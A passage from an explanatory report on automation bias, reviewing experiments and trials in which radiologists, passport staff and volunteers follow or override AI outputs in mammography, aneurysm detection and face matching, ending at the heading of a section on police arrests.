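In six other experiments, reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, although they gave too little weight to advice in general. The two sets of results are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see them make mistakes.

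*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) offers a broader explanation, based on a meta-analysis that, according to MIT Sloan, covered more than 160 earlier studies with over 80,000 participants. Jackson Lu, one of its authors, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer a human. An officer comparing two faces would often meet both conditions, so this account predicts that he will favour the software, though favouring it is different from failing to notice its errors.

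Rejecting a correct output can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

They also report that their participants rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. In the easier rounds, where all the features needed for a correct answer were visible, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45%. The 45% figure is a doubtful measure of aversion. It is based on about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer.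 A participant who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

Similarly, the figures for wrong advice are low because they are shares of all these trials. Kahn and colleagues estimated that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. The cadets had done much better in the practice rounds, but the groups still differed after a statistical adjustment for this.

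### When the system is better than the operator

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether two photographs show the same man. It is right in 95 of 100 cases, and an operator working alone is right in 80. The operator will be right in 95 cases if he always follows the system, but in only 80 if he overrides it whenever they disagree, because his final answer will then always be his own. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why a person should take part at all in such a situation, leaving aside ethical and legal reasons.

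The operator can add something only if he overrides the system selectively. If his errors are independent of the system's, the 100 cases divide as follows:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 76 | 4 |
| Operator wrong | 19 | 1 |

The operator and the system disagree in 23 cases, and the system is right in 19 of those. The operator gains a correct answer when he overrides a wrong output and loses one when he overrides a right output. If he overrides three of the four wrong outputs and two of the nineteen right ones, he gets 96 cases right. If he overrides two wrong outputs and five right ones, he gets 92. Perfect choices would give him 99. In the remaining case, both give the same wrong answer, so he needs new evidence, such as an alibi, but has no disagreement to prompt him to look for it.

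It is optimistic to assume that the errors are independent, because a face search tends to go wrong by returning lookalikes, who also fool people. In the worst case, the system is right in all 80 cases that the operator gets right. They would then disagree in 15 cases, and the system would be right in all of them, so overriding it could only add errors.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If each of the 100 outputs proposed an arrest, overriding the AI at every disagreement would prevent four wrongful arrests but give up 19 correct ones, which a police force might reasonably accept.

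*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which uses the typical spread of scores as its unit. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

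Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so more tasks are probably now like the hotel reviews, where the AI did better alone than with people.

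Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this result is too pessimistic. They went back to the 74 papers behind it and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With such feedback, humans and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible.

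Berger and colleagues also cite a criticism by Jessica Hullman and others, who argue that some experiments give participants too little information for even a rational person to find the right answer. A participant who follows the AI in such an experiment has not shown any bias.

The choice of participants also matters. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their real work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none.

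However, experts at work do not always get the feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend. A detective who rejects a correct candidate may never learn who committed the crime, and one who arrests the wrong man may not find out until prosecutors drop the case months later.

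## Radiologists given wrong AI readings

Radiologists' mistakes are easier to study than detectives' mistakes because researchers can usually find out what the image showed. A biopsy shows whether a lump is cancer, and a woman who is still well three years after a mammogram probably had no cancer at the time. Researchers can therefore assemble images with known answers, mix wrong AI suggestions with correct ones, and count how often radiologists follow the wrong ones. To measure deference, they can compare these results with readings of the same images made without AI.

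### Computer-aided detection

Breast radiologists had help from computers long before modern AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist would look at them again. Clinics in the United States adopted it widely, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit, writes the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

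In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues tested what happened when CAD missed a cancer. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with CAD, and 19 others judged the same sets without it. The sets included an unusually large share of cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly. Readers with CAD found fewer cancers on average than readers without it, and the difference was largest for the cancers CAD had missed. The extra misses look like omission errors, though the two groups may have differed in skill.

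### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion on which 1 means nothing abnormal and 5 means very probably cancer. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, the researchers deliberately made 12 wrong.

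| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the beginners, but still less than half the time. The beginners were also the most easily swayed towards a category that was too high. They gave the system a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and their own skill two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. It would be reasonable for someone with those views to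 follow the system.

Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not test radiologists without AI suggestions, so they cannot tell how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The 60-point gap for beginners includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones. If beginners working alone would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. If they would have graded 75% correctly, right suggestions added about 5 points and wrong ones took away about 55. Both estimates assume that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest.

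Even so, the wrong suggestions very likely made the readings less accurate. If they had not, beginners would have graded only a fifth of those twelve mammograms correctly on their own. The harm to patients is less clear, because the experiment counted any answer other than the exact category as an error. For example, a radiologist who records a 2, meaning a harmless finding, when the correct answer is 1 has made an error that would not change the woman's care.

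A smaller experiment on brain scans did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 scans with and without AI. On some of the scans, the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal both times, so the false alarms seem not to have affected them. Each figure comes from very few people, and the result for the most experienced readers could easily change with another group.

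Some of this deference may have little to do with AI. Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians human-written advice on chest X-rays and labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy whichever label it carried, according to a summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

### The Milan heatmap experiment

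In Milan, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested whether a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output, would make wrong advice easier to reject (*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, 2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. Two had little experience, two had a moderate amount and two had a lot.

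The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible, and did not tell the radiologists. Sometimes the recommendation appeared before the radiologist had decided and sometimes afterwards. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the results for 180 altered readings of each kind:

| | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first: radiologist followed the wrong recommendation | 65 (36.1%) | 32 (17.8%) |
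| AI shown second: radiologist changed a correct reading to match it | 61 (33.9%) | 31 (17.2%) |

Without heatmaps, these radiologists followed wrong AI recommendations about as often whether or not they had formed a view before seeing the AI. When they saw the AI first and had no heatmap, the least experienced pair followed the wrong recommendation 41.7% of the time and the most experienced pair 30.0%. Heatmaps lowered the least experienced pair's rate to 20.0%, but the most experienced pair still went wrong in about one altered case in six.

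The second row is the better measure of harm because it counts negative consultations. Some of the radiologists in the first row might have chosen the wrong category even without the AI, since neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. If the first reading was already wrong in some of the 180 cases, the rate of harmful changes among correct first readings was higher than 33.9%.

The heatmaps probably do not account for the whole improvement. All six radiologists used them in the last session, after seeing every examination twice. They may have remembered some cases, or learned to distrust a system that was so often wrong. Nobody did a third session without heatmaps, so the experiment cannot separate these effects from that of the heatmaps. The study's adjusted statistical model also gives a smaller effect than the raw counts. In the model, the odds of following a wrong first recommendation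 fell to 0.56 times their earlier level, which would lower a rate of 36% to about 24%, rather than to the 18% in the raw counts.

The fake AI in the Cologne experiment by Dratsch and colleagues displayed a heatmap, which readers could switch off. The heatmap did not stop them from following wrong suggestions. Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make an incorrect assessment more convincing.

The rate of about one in three cannot be generalised to hospitals, because all six radiologists worked at one centre and half of the examinations showed cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. The system's 30% error rate was also far above that of a system in clinical use. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that radiologists might defer more to a system that was usually right. But the planted errors were small shifts designed to escape notice, and real software may make cruder mistakes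 that a radiologist would spot.

### Cancers that the software failed to mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a study at Nottingham, tested readers on real mistakes made by a commercial product, Lunit. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 examinations without the software and again six weeks later with it. The software marked suspicious regions and gave each a score up to 100. The researchers had included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had marked.

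When the software missed a cancer, the median share of cancers the readers found fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. But when it marked a healthy woman's mammogram, the readers did better with the AI, clearing a median of 39% of these women, compared with 21% alone.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read it without the AI, but only two did so with it. The marks were technically false alarms, but their low scores may have helped by reassuring the readers. If so, the readers were responding to the scores as well as the marks.

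Another explanation is that the readers became less willing to recall anyone once they had the AI. That would explain why they found fewer of the cancers it missed and cleared more of the healthy women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found the same pattern across a whole set of examinations, not just those the software got wrong. With AI, radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and the share of healthy women they cleared rose from 67% to 86%. Radiologists in routine screening had originally found 61% of those cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Readers seem to recall women too readily in a test with many cancers, and software set up for ordinary screening may return them to their normal habits. That correction may account for part of the 32-point drop at Nottingham. Even so, 39% is a poor result for cancers that the same readers had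 mostly found before.

The Nottingham researchers also recorded the readers' eye movements. On cancers that the software had missed, readers' eyes paused, or fixated, 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to this reduced search. But fixations fell by only 6%, while detections fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. If so, telling them to search the whole image would not have helped much.

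Twelve radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) detected cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the researchers called a more efficient search. It is efficient if the software has marked the right place, but a cancer outside the marks gets less of the radiologist's time.

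Software companies could reduce missed cancers by lowering the score at which their software adds a mark. Taib and colleagues favour settings that minimise missed cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. But extra marks take time. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on examinations without marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, and a screening radiologist may read many examinations in a day.

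### Radiologists who ignore good advice

The experiments described so far were designed to test whether people follow bad advice. Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their colleagues gave radiologists a real AI's predictions for chest X-rays, and found mainly the opposite mistake, failing to follow good advice. Their paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information unavailable to the AI did.

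Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. The odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI then gives a positive output, which is also six times as likely in a patient with the disease. If the AI's evidence were entirely independent of the shadow, the odds would rise to 36 to 9, or 80%. If the AI had only picked up the same shadow, the probability would stay at 40%. The correct probability is usually somewhere between the two. A radiologist who assumes independence will be too confident when the AI agrees with her, even if she generally gives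 its output less weight than it deserves.

This is compatible with what happened in Cologne and Milan. A radiologist who moves halfway towards every AI prediction goes too far towards the wrong ones and not far enough towards the right ones. Telling her to trust the AI more would reduce one error and increase the other, unless she could recognize the wrong predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct their two errors, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. That conclusion is about average accuracy, and following it would remove the human check from the cases that went to the AI.

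The averages also hide large differences between radiologists. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system as it introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert. Radiologists agreed with 84% of these positive results and 97% of negative ones. After years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the alerts, while others accepted nearly all. How often they agreed was not clearly related to their experience.

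Radiologists rejected 30% of the alerts in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or stopped checking it properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations.

The agreement rate alone cannot show whether radiologists accepted too many alerts, because that depends on how often the alerts are correct. Earlier studies of similar software found that it detected 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. If this product performed equally well and one scan in ten showed a clot, only about 41% of its alerts would be correct, and radiologists who accepted 84% would accept far too many. If it instead cleared 98% of the scans without a clot, about 83% of its alerts would be correct, and accepting 84% would be reasonable, provided radiologists accepted the right ones.

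The radiologists who used the alerts a moderate amount, measured by how often they moved the cursor over them, agreed with the software 91% of the time. Those who used the alerts least and those who used them most both agreed 81% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the lightest users were bypassing the software and the heaviest users were checking it closely. If so, two radiologists who disagree with the software equally often may provide very different safeguards against its errors.

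### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence on the overall effect of AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women. Half had standard screening with two radiologists. For the other half, Transpara scored each examination and marked suspicious findings, and only examinations with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.0 when they did not. They also had 44% less reading to do with AI. These results did not show whether the radiologists were missing cancers that would appear later, so the researchers followed the women for two years.

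Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet* in January. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds after the first round has missed them. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The difference could be chance, and the figures are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial achieved its aim of showing that AI was not worse by more than 20%.

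Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, meaning that radiologists correctly cleared that share of the women without cancer. Radiologists using AI therefore found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

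Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the additional cancers may have been overdiagnosed. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the results might be worse with beginners like those in Cologne.

Screening programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 examinations after the programme introduced AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In the German study of Vara MG, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither programme assigned women to AI at random, so this evidence is weaker than the Swedish trial's.

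### How AI can mislead radiologists and still find more cancers

The reading experiments measure what happens when the software is wrong, and the screening trial measures the average over all cases. As with Skitka's automated aid, that average depends on how often the software is wrong:

net effect = (share of outputs that are right × gain from a right output) − (share that are wrong × loss from a wrong output)

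In a hypothetical group of 100 women with breast cancer, the software marks 90 of the cancers and misses ten. If a correct mark raises the radiologists' chance of finding a cancer by 11 percentage points, which is also an invented figure, they find about ten more of the 90. If a missing mark lowers their chance by 32 points, as it did in Nottingham, they find about three fewer of the other ten. Overall they find seven more cancers, which is close to the rise in sensitivity in Sweden, though the Swedish gain may have come about in another way. If the software missed 30 of the 100 cancers, the radiologists would find about eight more of the cancers it marked and about ten fewer of those it missed, so they would do better without it.

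In the Cologne and Milan experiments, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. This produced many examples of deference from a few readers, but it makes the experiments useless for judging whether a hospital should buy the software. The Swedish trial has the opposite weakness, because it cannot show what radiologists did with each wrong output. A cancer with a low score went to one radiologist instead of two, and that radiologist could also see the reassuring score. Some of the 82 women with interval cancers may have had a cancer that a second reader, or the same reader without the score, would have found. The trial's average result combines any such missed cancers with the larger number of women whose cancers the radiologists found because of the AI.

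AI can also be added to screening so that the first readers cannot defer to it. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so it could not make either of them overlook a cancer. The software acted as a third reader, and an examination with a high enough score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. The software could still influence the people in that meeting. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading.

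Doctors who use AI may lose skill over time, which would make them less able to catch its mistakes, including ones they would once have caught unaided. Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI that points out polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Before then, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI, according to Sánchez. The centres did not randomise patients, so differences between the patients may explain the drop.

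In an editorial on the Nottingham study, quoted by Hall, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good results might overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of images from its own patients. Such a test measures the software's errors without relying on radiologists to notice them one patient at a time.

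## How well people compare faces after the computer has answered

Many of the people who check face matches have no training in comparing faces, whereas radiologists spend years learning to read mammograms. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) cite a report that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained staff at seven US government agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. The case for a human check depends on such people being able to judge a match unaided.

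### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

People are excellent at recognising faces they know, but they are much worse at comparing photographs of strangers than everyday experience would lead them to expect. Psychologists call this task unfamiliar face matching. A man can usually pick out his brother in a blurred photograph because he has seen that face at many ages, from many angles and in different light. A detective who compares a shop camera still with a driver's licence has usually met neither person. With only the two pictures, he can't easily tell whether a difference between them comes from the faces or from the cameras.

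White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. They were no more accurate than students, and officers with more experience or training did no better than the rest. Individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%, according to a later summary in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022).

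### Passport staff and candidate lists

A police face search produces a list of lookalikes, which makes comparing faces harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on lists like those that Australian passport staff check for identity fraud. Commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most like an applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the weakest match with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that he or she was not there.

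The 24 passport staff who checked such lists at work were right 48.1% of the time, and 48 untrained people were right 47.6%. Someone who answered "not there" to every list would have scored 50% but would never have caught a fraud. Seven specialist examiners who investigate suspected fraud scored 69.1%. They overlooked the applicant as often as the others but were less likely to pick the wrong person, the error that matters most for a wrongful arrest.

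A third of the applicants were children, whose faces change quickly, and the older photographs of adults were nearly ten years old on average. Neither the children nor the time limit explains the poor scores, because students in a separate experiment with no time limit for each list correctly judged only 45.1% of the adults. White and colleagues suspect that the software made the task harder by finding closer lookalikes than a researcher could pick by hand, much as the FBI's search did with Mayfield's fingerprint.

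The researchers shuffled the candidates, so participants could not follow the software's ranking. The experiment therefore measured how well people match faces after the software has answered, not how much they defer to it.

### When people see an answer first

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested deference by showing people pairs of photographs with a label beside each pair. The label read "same", "different" or "unresolved", like the display that border staff see when they supervise automatic passport gates. The first two experiments had thirty students each, and in both, 60% of the labels were correct, 20% wrong and 20% unresolved.

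When the researchers told students to ignore the labels, a wrong label still lowered accuracy by eight or nine percentage points compared with a correct one. When they told another group to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong, the labels had more influence. These students correctly rejected 70% of the different-person pairs with a correct label, about the same as the 69% for pairs marked "unresolved", but only 48% of those with a wrong "same" label.

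In a third experiment, students saw no wrong labels until the last third of the task, and at first they received feedback showing that the labels were right. When the label was wrong, accuracy on different-person pairs fell by 39 points. This fits the finding that people check reliable automation less, but each student saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

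Fysh and Bindemann thought the labels might have drawn attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation on 376 volunteers, who judged 12 difficult pairs on paper. Some saw no labels. Others saw labels they believed came from a computer or another person. The researchers gave each pair a "same" label for half of these volunteers and a "different" label for the other half, so the labels carried no information.

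A label could raise the number of false matches by making people worse at telling faces apart, or by making them accept less resemblance before answering "same". The table converts Howard and colleagues' results to 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs, and adds an invented group that has become worse at telling faces apart.

| | "Same" answers to same-person pairs | "Same" answers to different-person pairs | Correct answers out of 200 |
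|---|---|---|---|
| "Different" label | 66 | 17 | 149 |
| No label | 70 | 19 | 151 |
| "Same" label | 72 | 25 | 147 |
| Invented group, worse at telling faces apart | 60 | 35 | 125 |

With a "same" label, volunteers answered "same" 97 times, compared with 83 times with a "different" label, but the number of correct answers hardly changed. The invented group answers "same" 95 times and gets far fewer pairs right. Signal detection theory, the standard method for analysing such judgements, measures the ability to tell the pairs apart as

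*d*′ = z(share of same-person pairs called "same") − z(share of different-person pairs called "same")

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A *d*′ of 0 means guessing. Howard and colleagues found a *d*′ of 1.39 without labels, 1.38 with "different" labels and 1.24 with "same" labels, differences small enough to be chance. The invented group's would be about 0.64. They concluded that labels had changed people's readiness to say "same" and not their ability to see differences, though their data could hide a small loss of ability.

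If they are right, reminding people to look carefully at the faces would do little good. Saying "same" more readily would also be sensible if "same" labels were nearly always correct. But when the culprit is not in the gallery, it can only produce false matches.

Labels from a computer and from a person had almost the same effect, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone than a computer's. A follow-up, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of the face. A blurred or shadowed image probably has a similar effect, since it also leaves less of the face to compare.

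Carragher and Hancock point out that the labels in the earlier experiments were wrong much more often than a good algorithm would be, and that neither experiment measured how well the same people did unaided. They ran five experiments in which people recruited online first judged 84 pairs of faces alone. Some then judged another 84 pairs with answers based on a real algorithm's scores. In the first two experiments, these answers were right for 82 of the 84 pairs (97.6%).

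People did better with a highly accurate algorithm than they had alone, but still worse than the algorithm by itself. In one experiment, the researchers put the algorithm's wrong answers on pairs of faces that more than 89% of people judge correctly alone. Participants often left even these mistakes uncorrected, and they overruled many correct answers.

### Ranks, scores and criminal records

A candidate list ranks the possible matches, and the ranking can influence the operator who checks them. Itiel Dror and colleagues studied this effect in 2012 by running fingerprint searches and shuffling the results before examiners saw them. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. In normal work the top print is more likely to be the right one, so the extra attention is reasonable.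 The danger is that a court may later treat the examiner's opinion as evidence independent of the computer's ranking.

Stewart and Kukucka ran a similar test with faces and 149 members of the public. Each participant compared a robber's picture with three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence" scores of 98, 90 and 84. When participants rated each candidate's resemblance to the robber on a seven-point scale, the candidate labeled 98 averaged 4.21 and the one labeled 84 averaged 3.20. But the scores didn't affect whom participants accused. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate.

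In a second task, the candidates came with biographical details, also assigned at random. One had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when this robbery took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man who had committed similar crimes, 26% (22 people) chose the man who had been in prison, and 23% chose the man who had served in the Coast Guard.

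Those 22 people had probably not read the details carefully, and most participants also failed a later memory check about the candidates. The comparison between scores and biographies is also weak because the first task used white faces and the second used Black faces, which the mostly white participants may have found harder to compare. Even so, the result suggests that a criminal record beside a photograph can matter more than a score. Such information is easy to find in a gallery of arrest photographs.

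Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, also found no clear effect of scores on choices. They modelled their test on the system used by the Italian police, which returns 50 candidates with a similarity percentage for each. Across three screen layouts, untrained participants answered correctly for an average of 64% of lists without percentages, 58% with them, and 59% with percentages they were told to ignore. These differences could be due to chance. The experiment had only 20 people in each of nine groups, so it could have missed a modest effect. It was also partly a test of memory, because participants had to memorise the face first.

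Together, the two experiments are evidence against the idea that a high number makes people choose the face it is attached to. The percentage in the Dillon case may have mattered more to the people who read it in the warrant application than to anyone comparing the photographs.

### Examiners, super-recognisers and averaging

Some people are much better at this task. Forensic facial examiners are trained to compare images feature by feature and may spend days on one pair. Super-recognisers have exceptional natural ability and often no training. On the passport candidate lists, seven super-recognisers scored 76% and the examiners 69%, a gap that could be chance, while students scored 46% (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*).

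In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 184 people and four algorithms the same 20 difficult pairs of faces. People rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

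| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| 57 facial examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons | 0.87 |
| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm (2017) | 0.96 |

The professionals and super-recognisers had three months to finish, while the students had one session, so some of the gap may come from differences in time and effort. A job title also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since each of the three groups of face specialists included at least one person who did worse than the median student.

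The researchers then converted the best algorithm's scores to the examiners' rating scale and averaged them with each examiner's ratings. The median score rose to a perfect 1.0, higher than for the algorithm alone or for two examiners together. A perfect score is easier to reach with only 20 pairs, but the result shows that people and algorithms can correct each other's mistakes.

This improvement depends on how accurate the person is. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, averaged the ratings of 73 people, from students to examiners, with the scores of an older algorithm that scored 0.947 alone. The average across all the pairings was 0.962, but about a quarter of them did worse than the algorithm. People helped if their score was no more than about 0.09 below the algorithm's. Using the algorithm alone instead of pairing it with anyone weaker raised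 the average to 0.969. The researchers chose that cut-off using the same 73 people, so it may work less well for others. On the 20 pairs from 2018, averaging everyone with the best algorithm gave 0.944, slightly worse than the algorithm's own 0.958.

In both studies, people made their judgements without seeing the algorithm's. An expert who sees the algorithm's answer first may judge less independently. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which viewers learned what a fictional super-recogniser had decided. Their accuracy and confidence shifted towards that decision, and those who were better at recognising faces were swayed just as much.

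In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) found that the people who did best with an algorithm's help tended to be good at matching faces without it. A police force could therefore gain by testing its staff and giving the comparisons to the best of them. Choosing by seniority would not achieve this, since years of service did not predict accuracy among the passport staff.

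### A detective with two photographs

An ordinary detective is probably closer to the volunteers and passport staff in these experiments than to the examiners. When he receives a candidate from a face search, the software has in effect already labelled the pair "same". Howard's volunteers rejected 75% of different-person pairs with that label, and Fysh and Bindemann's students rejected 48% when told to check carefully. On those figures, a detective who has only the photographs would stop between about half and three quarters of wrong identifications.

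The detective's agreement is therefore only modest evidence that the match is right. In the earlier example of a gallery of one million people, 31% of matches were right. If he answers "same" as often as Howard's volunteers did when they saw a "same" label, he will endorse 72% of the right matches and 25% of the wrong ones. About 56% of the matches he endorses will be right, and the rest will identify innocent people.

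The true figure could be higher for a detective with unusual ability and plenty of time, but it could easily be lower if the still is poor or the candidates are the very close lookalikes that a search of millions of faces can find.

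## How an investigative lead became an arrest

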